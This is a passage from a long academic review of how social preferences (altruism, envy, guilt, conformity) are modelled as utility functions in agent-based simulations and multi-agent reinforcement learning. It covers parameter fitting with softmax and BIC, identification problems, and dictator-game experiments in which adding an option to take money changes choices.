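Few researchers would recognise this as a typical form of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning programs usually do not know the formula for their reward and often have limited information, much like Jäger and Reisinger's agents. Jäger had earlier described the method as closely related to reinforcement learning. The comparison is between approximate and exact maximisation of the same function, and exact maximisers with the same values and information will agree when there is a single best answer.

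People with similar values behave differently, but Jäger and Reisinger did not check whether their agents differ by a realistic amount. All four agents learned from the same kind of random game, so their experiences differed only by chance.

Experience had a more meaningful effect in the segregation model in *Replacing Rules by Neural Networks*. Jäger trained the agents in a population with many blue agents and few red ones, then made the groups equal in size. Blue agents clustered tightly, while red agents settled for lower scores than they could have reached, because high scores had been rare for them during training. A modeller could use this effect to represent people who grew up in different conditions.

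### Whether a network is needed

Jäger and Reisinger call a neural network "absolutely necessary" for using the function, for two reasons. Agents know only the others' average contribution, so they cannot calculate the Gini coefficient. The effect of an agent's action also depends on what the other agents value and have learned.

Neither reason applies to the reported simulations. Every agent had a fairness value of 0, so the Gini coefficient had no effect on its utility. An agent's own payoff and the others' average payoff depend only on its contribution and the others' average contribution, both of which it knows. The others' values do not matter either, because each agent chooses its contribution for a given average contribution by the others.

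An agent with a fairness value above 0 needs to know how the others' contributions are spread. But it could form beliefs about the spread and choose the contribution with the highest expected utility, which is the usual approach in economics. Suppose an agent has a fairness value of 0.7 and no targets, and the others contribute an average of 10 in the original game, with a return of 0.4.

| Others' contributions | Gini coefficient if the agent gives 0 | Gini coefficient if it gives 10 | Best response |
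|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 0.077 | 0 | 10 |
| 0, 10, 20 | 0.179 | 0.144 | 0 |

Giving 10 reduces inequality by more than twice as much when the others are equal. If the agent thinks the equal pattern is at least twice as likely as the unequal one, it should give 10. We can work this out without a network.

Training a network on random play also builds in a belief about the other players' contributions, but this belief is implicit in the training data, so a modeller can't inspect or change it as easily as a stated one. The network learns the average utility that followed each action when the others contributed random amounts. If real players' contributions are less spread out than random ones, the network will underestimate how much giving reduces inequality.

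*Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) puts the payoffs of a two-player game into Fehr and Schmidt's formula. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate, but if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Against a cooperator, cooperating has a utility of 3 and defecting has a utility of 5 − 5 × guilt, so a player cooperates if guilt is above 0.4.

Learning is more useful when an agent must make hundreds of moves and nobody can list every possible situation. Even then, a modeller may not need a utility function to predict what people will do.

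### Predicting contributions without a utility function

Wunder, Suri and Watts (2013), in *Empirical Agent Based Models of Cooperation in Public Goods Games*, built simulated players directly from data from online experiments. In each game, 24 players were connected in a network, and each shared contributions with five neighbours. Games lasted ten rounds, with an endowment of 10 points per round. In some games, computers filled four positions and always gave either everything or nothing.

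Their three-parameter model predicts a player's next contribution from the player's last one and the neighbours' last average:

next contribution = b₁ × own last contribution + b₂ × D × neighbours' last average

The factor D depends on the third parameter and falls to 1 in the final round, when generosity can no longer encourage the neighbours to give. Suppose b₁ is 0.5, b₂ is 0.2 and D starts at about 2. A player who gave 8 and whose neighbours averaged 6 will give 4 + 2.4 = 6.4 early in the game but only 4 + 1.2 = 5.2 in the last round.

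Wunder and colleagues tested each model on games they had not used to fit it. This model had a typical error of 2.18 points with one set of parameters for everybody, and 1.82 with separate parameters for each player. It also closely reproduced the average contributions over time. A version with a hump-shaped response to the neighbours was no more accurate overall.

The model matched the average contribution but not how individual players behaved. Most real contributions were 0 or 10, and people tended to jump from one to the other. The model predicted that generous players would reduce their contributions gradually, so too many simulated players contributed amounts in between.

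Wunder and colleagues solved this by treating the prediction as a probability. Suppose a player gave 10 last time and the model predicts 7. In a simplified version of their solution, the player gives 10 again with a probability of 70% and otherwise gives nothing. The average is still 7, but nobody gives 7. (Their full version also includes a small chance of a random amount.)

A score measures the mismatch between the predicted and real distributions, with 0 meaning a perfect match. The average score fell from 1.83 to 0.48. A standard learning model, in which players become more likely to repeat actions that brought them high utility, scored 1.12.

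Jäger and Reisinger's agents have not been tested this way. However, their function can predict how people will respond to new payoffs, which Wunder and colleagues acknowledge their own model cannot do because it doesn't describe how players evaluate the game. A convincing test of the four-part function would be to fit its values in some games and use them to predict the full distribution of contributions in games with different returns.

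### Social utility as a reward

Reinforcement learning researchers had already given agents social preferences, mainly to make them cooperate. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) used Fehr and Schmidt's function as a reward in two five-player video games. In Cleanup, agents collect apples from a field, but apples grow only if an agent leaves the field to clear waste from the water supply. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more remain nearby, and never grow back once an area is empty. In both games, agents can pay 1 point to fine another agent 50 points.

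Fehr and Schmidt's function compares final payoffs, but in these games rewards arrive at different times. An agent that has just picked an apple has not necessarily collected more than the others overall. Hughes and colleagues therefore had agents compare running totals in which older rewards gradually count for less.

Selfish agents failed to cooperate in either game. Guilt solved the problem in Cleanup, with two of the five agents regularly cleaning up. Envy worked better in Harvest, because envious agents fined those who took too much. One envious agent could be enough to preserve the apples, but the group lost a great deal to fines. Guilt worked only if most of the group had it, since selfish agents could exploit those who did.

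McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents a target for how rewards should be divided. They expressed the division as an angle, as in research on social value orientation:

utility = own reward − w × |target angle − actual angle|

The tangent of the actual angle is the others' average reward divided by the agent's own. A target of 45° means equal rewards, and a target of 90° means everything goes to the others. The penalty resembles the conformity term in the four-part function, except that each agent can have a different target ratio and the penalty applies to any departure from it.

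McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, which played in groups of five. In populations where every agent had a target of 90°, total rewards were high but most went to a few agents. Because every agent's target favoured giving the apples to others, most agents did the work and a few specialised in eating. Populations with mixed targets had a higher median reward (27.8 versus 15.8 in a version of Harvest, and 14.4 versus 4.2 in Cleanup).

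In both studies, agents with identical preferences learned different roles, which contradicts the idea that reinforcement learning makes identical agents behave alike. In Jäger and Reisinger's test, each agent had one best contribution for a given average. But in Cleanup, an agent's best action depends on whether another agent is already cleaning, so small differences early in training can grow into a division of labour.

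### Altruism and fairness in one reward

Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022) used the constant-elasticity function as the reward in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*. The share parameter represents altruism, and the curvature parameter represents fairness. The paper appeared online in July 2026, but its conference reference and comparison methods are several years older.

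The function cannot handle negative rewards directly, so Wei and colleagues applied it to gains and losses separately and subtracted one result from the other. They also used the rewards that would follow an action instead of those already received, so an agent that cleans the river gets credit for the apples that grow later.

Pairs of agents trained in Cleanup and Harvest. In the harder version of Cleanup, half of all attempts to clean failed. The comparison agents were selfish, received the pair's average reward, or had Fehr and Schmidt's preferences. The table shows ten trials of the harder Cleanup game and the results for Harvest. Rewards are the pair's total per time step, and equality is 1 when both agents get the same reward.

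| Agents | Cleanup: trials in which both clean | Cleanup: reward | Cleanup: equality | Harvest: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness | 9 of 10 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Average reward | 0 of 10 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.58 |
| Selfish | 0 of 10 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Inequity aversion | 2 of 10 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.43 |

In all ten trials, the two agents that received the average reward split into one cleaner and one free rider. They always received the same reward, so this is an especially clear case of identical preferences leading to different behaviour.

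Wei and colleagues also varied the altruism and fairness parameters separately in Cleanup. As altruism increased, agents cleaned more, but extreme altruism led to very unequal rewards and work. A stronger preference for equality hardly changed the total cleaning but made agents share it more evenly. In Harvest, altruism mattered much more than fairness. These results support including both motives in one function, since each affected something the other did not.

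The comparison with inequity aversion is less clear because the new agents had different preferences from the inequity-averse ones and also looked ahead, so either change could explain the higher reward. Wei and colleagues also searched for parameter values that worked well in each game, and used only one random seed in Harvest. The curvature parameter was 0.2 in Cleanup and 0.6 in Harvest, so even this general function needed different values in different settings.

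The chosen values are also unlike most people's preferences. With a share parameter of 0.3, an agent gives the other's reward more than twice the weight of its own. The average weight in Frei and colleagues' four-year study was 0.44. This kind of research can show which preferences help a group cooperate, but not which ones people have.

### Payoffs that agents cannot see

In all three of these studies, agents learn from rewards that depend on what others receive. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) object that people cannot directly observe how rewarding an experience is for someone else. Their agents see what other agents do and what happens to them, but not the rewards those agents receive. Each agent learns to predict its own reward, then uses the same predictions to estimate what it would have received in another agent's place.

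Mohamed and colleagues tested this in Cleanup, Escape Room and a version of Harvest. In Escape Room, some agents must lose reward by pulling a lever so that others can leave. The best of the new agents earned more in total than selfish agents in all three games. In Escape Room and Cleanup, they did as well as agents with access to the true rewards. In Harvest, agents with that access earned a higher total, but almost all of the extra went to one agent. The estimates are most reliable when the same events are rewarding for everyone. If tastes differ, an agent that loves apples will overestimate how much others enjoy them.

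The four-part function has a similar problem. Jäger and Reisinger's agents know only the average contribution, but an agent with a positive fairness value would still lose utility whenever the payoffs behind that average were unequal. A person cannot be upset by inequality they don't know about. To represent what people feel when they choose, a modeller should base the fairness term on the payoffs the agent believes others receive, and must then specify that belief.

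## Fitting utility functions to choices and deciding how general to make them

To simulate particular people, a modeller has to infer the parameters of a utility function from their choices. This requires a rule that allows for inconsistent choices and a set of choices varied enough to tell one motive from another.

### From choices to parameters

In the first example, Ann chose between £7 for herself with £1 for Ben (division A) and £6 each (division B). If she puts a weight of 0.5 on Ben's payoff, the utilities are 7.5 and 9, so she should always pick B. Real people don't always choose the same way twice, and a single choice of A would rule this weight out completely. Researchers therefore usually assume that people choose better options more often, but not always. The most common version is the softmax rule:

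probability of B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(utility of B − utility of A) / τ))

The temperature parameter τ sets how random the choices are. Ann picks B with 82% probability if τ is 1 and 62% if τ is 3.

We estimate her weight by finding the value that makes her actual choices most probable. Suppose she faces this choice ten times and picks B eight times. The usual measure of misfit, the loss, is the negative sum of the natural logarithms of the model's probabilities for her choices. With τ = 1, the loss is 11.1 for a weight of 0 and 5.0 for a weight of 0.5. The best weight is 0.48, which predicts B 80% of the time.

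With τ = 3, however, the same ten choices imply a weight of 1.03, and as τ approaches 0 the estimate approaches 0.2. A single repeated choice cannot show whether Ann is generous but erratic or less generous but consistent. A second choice, in which she gives up a different amount to help Ben, would distinguish these possibilities.

Under the softmax rule, the size of utility differences also matters. Zoë's two formulas, 0.7 ln(x) + 0.3 ln(y) and x^0.7 × y^0.3, rank all divisions in the same order. But with τ = 1, the first predicts that she chooses a £140/£60 split over £100 each only 52% of the time, while the second predicts that she almost always does.

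Adding parameters nearly always reduces the loss, so researchers often compare functions by BIC, which is k × ln(n) + 2 × loss for k parameters and n choices. A lower BIC is better.

### Three motives but two measurable quantities

Suppose we want to measure Ann's altruism w, envy α and guilt β together. (Here α is not the marginal return.) With x for her payoff and y for Ben's, the simplest function is

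U = x + w × y − α × max(0, y − x) − β × max(0, x − y)

Collecting the terms gives

when Ann is ahead: U = (1 − β)x + (w + β)y  
when Ann is behind: U = (1 + α)x + (w − α)y

In both lines the two coefficients add up to 1 + w. As long as w is above −1, we can divide the whole function by 1 + w without changing any ranking. The result is Fehr and Schmidt's function, without altruism and with these values:

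new envy = (α − w) / (1 + w)  
new guilt = (β + w) / (1 + w)

Every set of three values therefore has a twin with only two. For example:

| w, α, β | When ahead | When behind |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.6x + 0.6y | 1.4x − 0.2y |
| 0, 0.167, 0.5 | 0.5x + 0.5y | 1.167x − 0.167y |

Each value in the first row is 1.2 times the corresponding value in the second, so two people with these values rank every possible division the same way. Noise in their choices doesn't distinguish them either, because they choose each option with the same probability if the first person's temperature is also 1.2 times as high. Choices between two people's payoffs reveal only two exchange rates, one for when Ann is ahead and one for when she is behind.

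The proof works because the gap is one payoff minus the other. If the altruism term were curved, for example if it used the square root of Ben's payoff, no change in envy and guilt could replace it.

Adding people is a less reliable way to tell the parameters apart. In a group of n, we can still rewrite the others' total payoff in terms of Ann's own payoff, her shortfalls and her leads. If w applies to each other person's payoff, the conversion is the same except that (n − 1)w replaces w. Different parameters can therefore still predict the same choices within any one group size, but two people who choose identically in pairs can choose differently in threes. For example, if both others rise from 10 to 20 points while the chooser stays at 10, the first person in the table is indifferent and the second objects. If w instead applies to the others' average payoff, even changing the group size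 doesn't separate the two people.

Engelmann (2012), in *How not to extend models of inequality aversion*, used this equivalence to criticise several attempts to improve Fehr and Schmidt's model by adding a concern for the total payoff. Adding this concern is equivalent to a simpler change that needs no extra parameter, unless researchers compare games with different numbers of players. In that case, Engelmann argues, the extended model makes implausible predictions. For example, the first person in the table would resent a richer person's gain in a pair, but in a group of 11 would be glad if all ten richer people gained.

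Terms that use other facts about the group, such as the worst-off person's payoff or the Gini coefficient, can also break the tie once there are three people. Clavien and Chapuisat (2016), in *The evolution of utility functions and psychological altruism*, argue more generally that a game cannot distinguish two utility functions if both lead to similar outcomes in it. Levine's weight, which depends on the other person's character, produces the same behaviour as a fixed weight if players can learn nothing about each other.

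### A search through 526 functions

In *Inferring Hidden Motives*, Stanley, Zhang and Lewis tried to separate these motives by varying both the payoffs and the utility functions far more than earlier studies had. In their main experiment, 73 students repeatedly chose between two divisions of points with another student, or predicted the other's choice. Each payoff was a random whole number from 1 to 5, which allowed 625 different choices. Stanley and colleagues produced 526 candidate utility functions by switching on and off 17 features, such as altruism, exponents and separate terms for envy and guilt.

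The function with the lowest BIC has seven parameters. For option A, when the alternative is option B, it is

U(A) = s × (own payoff in A − own payoff in B)^γ₁  
 + w × (other's payoff in A − other's payoff in B)^γ₂  
 − α × (shortfall in A)^γ₃ − β × (lead in A)^γ₃

Here s is self-interest. (When a difference is negative, the exponent has to apply to its size, with the minus sign kept.)

The next table shows how some features changed BIC on average when everything else stayed the same.

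| Feature | Average change in BIC |
|---|---|
| Exponents | −1,303 |
| Separate envy and guilt | −473 |
| Altruism | −448 |
| Any comparison between the two people | −203 |
| A rule that only the smaller or larger payoff counts | +630 |
| Ratios of payoffs instead of differences | +894 |

The result for ratios doesn't count against Jäger and Reisinger's conformity term, because Stanley and colleagues compared each person's payoffs in the two options. They compared different people's payoffs using differences, except in a penalty for receiving more or less than half of the total. That penalty improved BIC by 538 on average, but they tested it with only 24 pairs of functions.

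None of the classic functions came near the top:

| Function | Rank out of 526 | BIC above the best |
|---|---|---|
| Andreoni and Miller | 255 | 1,847 |
| Charness and Rabin | 268 | 1,934 |
| Linear sum | 273 | 1,951 |
| Fehr and Schmidt | 292 | 2,118 |
| Engelmann and Strobel | 338 | 2,441 |
| Bolton and Ockenfels | 454 | 3,136 |

These ranks partly depend on how Stanley and colleagues wrote the functions. Their best two-parameter function adds a person's own payoff to a weight times the other person's payoff, with both payoffs raised to the same power. For anyone with a positive weight, it can rank outcomes exactly as Andreoni and Miller's function does, yet its BIC is more than 1,000 points lower. The difference must come from people with negative weights, the ranges allowed for the parameters or how the two versions handle noise, rather than from how generous people trade one payoff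 for another.

### The price of seven parameters

A good fit is of little use if the parameter estimates are unreliable. Stanley and colleagues simulated 73 people with known parameters, fitted the best function of each size to 60 choices per person and correlated the estimates with the true values. For the seven-parameter function, the correlation averaged 0.63. It was 0.83 for self-interest and 0.86 for altruism, but only 0.60 for guilt, 0.39 for the exponent on own payoff and 0.37 for the exponent on inequality.

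The published BIC scores also include too small a penalty for parameters. Stanley and colleagues fitted separate parameters for each person but counted each parameter only once, as if all 73 people shared the same seven values. The last column below gives BIC scores that count every person's parameters, assuming about 94 responses per person, the number implied by the published scores.

| Parameters per person | Average correlation with true values | Published BIC | BIC counting each person's parameters |
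|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 6,557 | 6,880 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 5,882 | 6,528 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 5,555 | 6,525 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 5,350 | 6,642 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 5,301 | 6,916 |
| 6 | 0.45 | 5,248 | 7,186 |
| 7 | 0.63 | 5,113 | 7,374 |
| 8 | 0.49 | 5,140 | 7,724 |
| 9 | 0.44 | 5,130 | 8,038 |

By this measure, the best functions have two or three parameters. The two-parameter function has altruism and an exponent, and the three-parameter function has envy, guilt and an exponent. Their scores are almost identical, so even with payoffs this varied, it is hard to tell whether people care about others' payoffs or about inequality.

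The seven-parameter function also isn't a utility function in the usual sense, because the value it gives an option depends on the alternative. Suppose someone has a weight of 1 on their own payoff and 0.3 on the other's, doesn't mind inequality, and has exponents of 0.83 and 1.34, close to the averages in the study. They compare three divisions, with their own payoff first: (1, 5), (2, 3) and (3, 1). They prefer (2, 3) to (1, 5) and (3, 1) to (2, 3), but prefer (1, 5) to (3, 1). Assigning a single number to each division can't represent this cycle. A modeller whose agents choose among more than two options would do better with the best five-parameter function, which gives each outcome a value that doesn't depend on the alternatives.

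### What the estimates say about people

The average participant had a weight of 0.68 on their own payoff, 0.05 on the other person's payoff, 0.02 on envy and 0.26 on guilt. Only the relative sizes of the weights are meaningful, because multiplying all the weights and the temperature by the same number leaves the predictions unchanged. The exponents were 0.83 for own payoff, 1.34 for the other person's payoff and 1.38 for inequality, so doubling an inequality more than doubled its effect on utility.

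Stanley and colleagues conclude that people value their own payoff about nine times as much as a stranger's. They averaged the ratios for 30 people, after excluding those with negative weights, and a few people who put very little weight on others can raise that average a lot. The same 30 people put an average of 75.5% of their total weight on themselves, a ratio of about three to one.

Guilt was larger than envy for 68% of people, but in Nunnari and Pozzi's meta-analysis, average envy was higher than average guilt. Stanley and colleagues suggest that earlier studies overstated envy relative to guilt partly because they left out altruism. In the linear case, however, the conversion formulas imply that leaving out altruism has the opposite effect, making estimates of envy too low and estimates of guilt too high for people who have some altruism.

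A third of people had a negative weight on the other's payoff, which Stanley and colleagues interpret as spite or sadism. But a person with a weight of −0.1 and guilt of 0.3 would still help someone poorer, because in the linear case their overall weight on that person's payoff is 0.2. The proof above also shows that splitting inequality into envy and guilt is not enough to identify both in a linear function that includes altruism, contrary to what Stanley and colleagues state. In their function, only curvature can separate these parameters, and they could not estimate two of the three exponents well.

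The design has other limits. Students received course credit instead of money and had eight seconds for each response. They often knew they might meet the same person again, so some kindness or spite may have been strategic. Nobody could lose points, and there was never a third person. Stanley and colleagues compared the functions on the same responses they used to fit them, so the scores don't measure how well any function would predict choices in a new game.

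### Types of people and types of function

So far, everybody has had the same function with different parameter values. When Stanley and colleagues allowed two functions, the winning one fitted 36 people better and another fitted 37 better. In the second function, people judge each payoff as a gain or a loss relative to 3, the middle of the scale, and can weigh losses differently from gains. Using two functions instead of one improved the fit only slightly, from 95.4% to 98.1% of the gain over chance that was possible when every person had their own best function.

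Other researchers keep one function and sort people into a few groups with similar parameters. In 2019, Adrian Bruhin, Ernst Fehr and Daniel Schunk reported three types of people: the strongly altruistic, the moderately altruistic, and those who dislike being behind but are otherwise selfish. None of the groups was purely selfish. The types were stable over time and helped predict behaviour in other games. Separate estimates for each person added little to those predictions, as we would expect if individual estimates are very noisy.

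This is encouraging for agent-based modellers, who could fill a simulation with three kinds of agent instead of estimating values for everyone. Real people may not fall into three distinct kinds, though, because a few groups can also summarise preferences that vary smoothly.

People seem to judge others' preferences by degree rather than by type. In a separate experiment by Stanley and colleagues, 83 people learned to predict four computer players with fixed preferences. A model in which people place others on fine scales of self-interest and altruism fit better, with a loss of 5,811, than the best of more than 15,000 models in which people sort others into a few types, which had a loss of about 8,470. The experiment tested how people judge others, so it doesn't show how preferences are distributed.

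### Do parameters carry over to other games?

A general utility function is most useful if a person's parameter values from one game predict their choices in another. Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2006), in *A Within-Subject Analysis of Other-Regarding Preferences*, had the same people play an ultimatum game, a dictator game, a prisoner's dilemma in which players move in turn, and a public goods game. They estimated each person's envy and guilt and used these estimates to test Fehr and Schmidt's model across games. The model had some predictive power for the group as a whole, but tests on individuals could give markedly different results.

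A model can correctly predict a group's overall behaviour while being wrong about many of its members. Suppose that, based on choices in a dictator game, a model predicts that 40 of 100 people feel enough guilt to cooperate in a new game, and 40 people do cooperate. The total is exactly right, but if guilt in the first game is unrelated to cooperation in the second, we would expect the model to have identified only 16 of the 40 cooperators. This may not matter for a simulation of average contributions, but it matters a great deal if the simulated agents keep their values while moving between situations, or if generous agents are supposed to find and help each other.

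Some of the apparent change in preferences may be a change in how randomly people choose. In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues collected over 90,000 choices in 2,416 two-player games. A model with the same parameters in every game achieved 82% of a neural network's improvement over random guessing, and one whose parameters varied with the game achieved 97%. Much of the gain came from allowing choices to be more random in games that were harder to work out. These models concern strategy and risk, not social preferences, but the same problem could arise when fitting altruism with one temperature for all games, because the extra randomness in a more confusing game can look like a different degree of altruism.

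### Can a flexible function be wrong?

Carpenter described the fear that economists could explain any behaviour by adding terms to the utility function. Hodgson (2025), in *Altruism and morality*, argues that this problem affects utility maximisation in general. If somebody prefers $4 to $5, we can always say that they enjoy losing or like to see others win. Since nobody can observe utility, no experiment can show that people fail to maximise it. Hodgson argues that economists' predictions come from additional assumptions about what people want, but accepts that utility maximisation may still be useful as a general starting framework.

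This criticism applies to the idea that people maximise *something*. A formula with fixed terms and parameter values can be wrong, because it predicts who will accept which offer. It is harder to say whether the criticism applies when researchers fix the terms but choose the values after seeing the data.

Fehr and Schmidt's model led to a dispute of this kind. In *On the Explanatory Value of Inequity Aversion Theory*, Shaked (2006) argued that the theory can accommodate nearly all behaviour, so its good fit explains little. Shaked and Ken Binmore also criticised how Fehr and Schmidt had chosen their mix of envy and guilt. Fehr and Schmidt replied that they had looked for one principle to explain why people act selfishly in competitive markets and in the last rounds of public goods games, but fairly in bargaining and trust games. They wanted a theory simple enough to use inside larger models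 and precise enough to test.

The ultimatum game leaves a lot of freedom in choosing the values for envy and guilt. A responder with envy of 4 accepts as little as £4.44 out of £10 and one with envy of 10 accepts as little as £4.76, so researchers can hardly tell them apart. They can't learn anything about guilt from responders' choices, because every responder in the model accepts any offer of more than half.

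Experiments have contradicted Fehr and Schmidt's model, so it does not fit every possible choice. In Engelmann and Strobel's game N, only one student in 30 chose the division that the model predicts. That prediction depends on the assumption that guilt is never larger than envy. Without that assumption, the model predicts that anyone whose guilt is more than one and a half times their envy would choose division A, as most students did. Nunnari and Pozzi found that envy exceeded guilt in fewer than half of the estimates they compared. Dropping the assumption for that reason improves the model's fit, but the model then rules out fewer choices.

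Khan (2009) went further towards generality in *Modeling Social Preferences*, arguing that a model should both explain results in varied situations and agree with psychological intuition, and that no existing model did both. In his "all-encompassing" alternative, altruism, reciprocity and intentions all work by changing what a person considers a fair share. To predict behaviour in a new experiment, a researcher must first predict how the experiment will change that share. Much of the explanation therefore has to come from outside the function.

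### Measuring what a function rules out

Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, measure a function's flexibility by fitting it to randomly generated data sets that respect a few basic conditions, such as that people prefer more money to less. For each data set, they divide the function's error by the error of a naive rule, and the average of these ratios is the function's restrictiveness. A function that fits every random data set perfectly has a restrictiveness of 0, and one that never beats the naive rule has a restrictiveness of 1. They also calculate completeness, the share of the possible improvement over the naive rule that the function achieves on real data, and a good function scores high on both measures.

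They tested versions of prospect theory on the amounts of certain money that people considered as good as each of 25 lotteries.

| Parameters that can vary | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Value of money and two for probabilities | 95% | 0.29 |
| Two for probabilities | 91% | 0.49 |
| Value of money only | 18% | 0.81 |

The three-parameter version fits real choices very well, but it also fits most invented ones fairly well. Leaving out the parameter for the value of money reduces accuracy only slightly and rules out many more of the invented choices. Fudenberg and colleagues found that two models with the same number of parameters can differ substantially in restrictiveness, so counting parameters doesn't give the same information. According to the later journal version, *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2026), Schwaninger has since applied the restrictiveness measure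 to bargaining between people who dislike inequality.

Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, adds that researchers rarely treat all parameter values as equally plausible. Einsiedler therefore drew values from the ranges found in earlier studies instead of fitting them to the new data. With these values, prospect theory kept 66% of its completeness, expected utility (the standard theory of risky choice) kept 85%, and disappointment aversion kept only 3%. The formulas alone ruled out little conceivable behaviour, but the usual parameter ranges ruled out most of what the formulas allowed.

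A small example shows the same effect for social preferences. Suppose Ann has 20 points and Ben has 5, or Ann has 5 and Ben has 20. In each case, Ann decides separately whether she would give up 1 point for Ben to gain 5 points, 2 points or 1 point. Her six yes-or-no decisions can form 64 different patterns. Following an older measure by Reinhard Selten, we can count how many of these patterns each utility function can produce exactly, leaving ties aside.

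| Function | Patterns allowed, out of 64 |
|---|---|
| Selfish | 1 |
| Linear sum with any weight | 4 |
| Fehr and Schmidt, envy and guilt not negative | 4 |
| Fehr and Schmidt, envy and guilt of any sign | 16 |
| Altruism, envy and guilt, all of any sign | 16 |

Under Fehr and Schmidt's parameter limits, Ann never gives when she has less than the other person. Removing those limits allows four times as many patterns of choices. Adding altruism after that allows no new patterns, as the identification proof implies.

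### Testing the four-part function

Jäger and Reisinger's function avoids the exact tie between altruism, envy and guilt because its terms bend at targets and use ratios, but one choice can still have several explanations. If a dictator passes 40 of 100 tokens, each worth one point to either person, the gift fits both an altruism target of 40 points and a conformity target of two thirds, since 40 is two thirds of 60. The next table shows what each explanation predicts for someone with no other values when tokens are worth more or less to the recipient. The last row assumes that the modeller recalculates the largest possible payoff for every task, so a target of 0.4 means 80 points when each token is worth two points to the recipient.

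| Explanation of the gift | Tokens worth 1 | Tokens worth 2 | Tokens worth ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism target of 40 points | 40 | 20 | 80 |
| Conformity target of two thirds | 40 | 25 | 57 |
| Altruism target of 0.4, recalculated | 40 | 40 | 80 |

Varying the price separates altruism from conformity, but only if the modeller has already decided what counts as the largest possible payoff.

A person's choices may also fail to reveal their target. If they receive between 30% and 60% of the maximum in every option, their choices cannot distinguish a self-interest target of 0.1 from one of 0.3, because every option meets both. Their choices also cannot distinguish a target of 0.6 from one of 1, because raising the target from 0.6 to 1 adds the same shortfall to every option. An experimenter would need to offer options both above and below each person's target without knowing in advance where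 it is.

The multiplier λ causes problems when choices are noisy. In Dana's first example, any λ above about 0.095 led to the same choice, but under the softmax rule λ also affects how often she makes it. With a temperature of 1, she chooses the equal division 96% of the time if λ is 10 and 57% of the time if λ is 1. The problem remains at low temperatures. With a temperature of 0.1 and a λ of 10, a person picks an option with a reward advantage of 0.03 only 57% of the time, but avoids falling short of a target by an extra tenth of the maximum more than 99.99% of the time. Real people may not be so much more reliable about targets than about other things, so a modeller should estimate λ from choices instead of fixing it at 10.

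None of the 526 functions had personal targets. The closest was the one that fitted 37 people better, in which the value of a payoff can change more steeply below 3 points than above. In a game with a maximum of 5 points, this resembles a self-interest target of 0.6. The better fit is some support for a bend in the utility function, though Stanley and colleagues put the bend at 3 points for everyone and did not test other values.

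Nobody seems to have measured how restrictive the four-part function is, but it allows patterns outside the 16 in the last example. Suppose Ann has an altruism target of 0.84, a conformity target of 0.2 and no other values, and the largest possible payoff is 25. She has 5 points and Ben has 20. She would give up a point to give Ben 1 or 2 more, but not to give him 5 more. Ben reaches her altruism target at 21 points, and beyond that she minds how far ahead he is. An experimenter could easily look for people like Ann. If there are very few, allowing for them only makes it easier for the function to fit noise.

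Besides fitting the published function's four parameters, the modeller has to decide where payoffs start, what the largest payoff is, how to treat a group in which everybody has nothing, and how noisy choices are. In the public goods game, changing the starting point alone could move a hump from 3 units to 10. If the modeller makes these decisions after seeing the data, they work like extra parameters that BIC would not penalise.

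## Choices that no function of final payoffs can represent

Some choices would defeat an outcome-based utility function even if the modeller knew the right starting point and the best value for every parameter. Whatever its functional form, such a function implies two things:

- If two situations offer the same payoffs, people choose the same way in both.
- If a menu gains a new option, none of the old options becomes more popular.

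The second point holds because someone who likes one outcome best must still like it best when other options are removed. It also holds if people make random errors that follow the softmax rule, since adding an option can only lower the probability of choosing each existing one. Experimenters have found exceptions to both points.

### Adding an option to take

List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, gave dictators $10 and recipients $5. Gifts became rarer when dictators could also take $1. In two other groups, dictators could take up to $5. In one of these groups, the players had first earned their $10 and $5 by sorting mail for a charity for half an hour.

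In *Give and Take in Dictator Games*, Cappelen, Nielsen and colleagues (2012) repeated the comparison online with Danish adults. The dictator started with 200 kroner and the recipient with 100. The researchers suspected that an option to take might make dictators feel that all the money was theirs, so in half of the groups each player earned 150 kroner by counting coloured cells, which gave both an equal claim to the total. The last column of the table is calculated from the average gifts.

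| People | Dictators could | Dictators | Gave something | Average gift | Share of all the money kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US students | Give up to $5 | 24 | 71% | $1.33 | 58% |
| US students | Also take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 | 64% |
| US students | Also take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 | 83% |
| US students, after work | Also take up to $5 | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 | 73% |
| Danish adults | Give up to 100 kr | 111 | 74% | 29 kr | 57% |
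| Danish adults | Also take up to 100 kr | 109 | 34% | −21 kr | 74% |
| Danish adults, after work | Give up to 100 kr | 106 | 71% | 31 kr | 56% |
| Danish adults, after work | Also take up to 100 kr | 104 | 36% | −24 kr | 75% |

The lower averages are weak evidence by themselves, because some dictators who gave nothing may have wanted to take money. The share who gave something is more informative. Under the linear sum, Zoë's formula or Fehr and Schmidt's function, a dictator who prefers giving $1 to giving nothing also prefers giving nothing to taking $1, so adding the option to take should not change the number of givers.

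A more complicated function could turn some givers into takers, but no function of payoffs fits the students who had worked. Of those 47 dictators, 31 (66%) neither gave nor took. When dictators could only give, 7 of 24 (29%) left the money as it was. The same outcome became more than twice as popular on a longer menu. (The work may have contributed to this, but it did not change the payoffs.)

In Denmark, allowing dictators to take money reduced giving just as much when both players had earned the money, so uncertainty about who owned it cannot explain the effect. List suggests that the available options change the social norm. Giving nothing looks entirely selfish when a dictator can only give, but not when the dictator could have taken money. Cappelen and colleagues consider their results consistent with both a norm of this kind and a wish to appear less than fully selfish.

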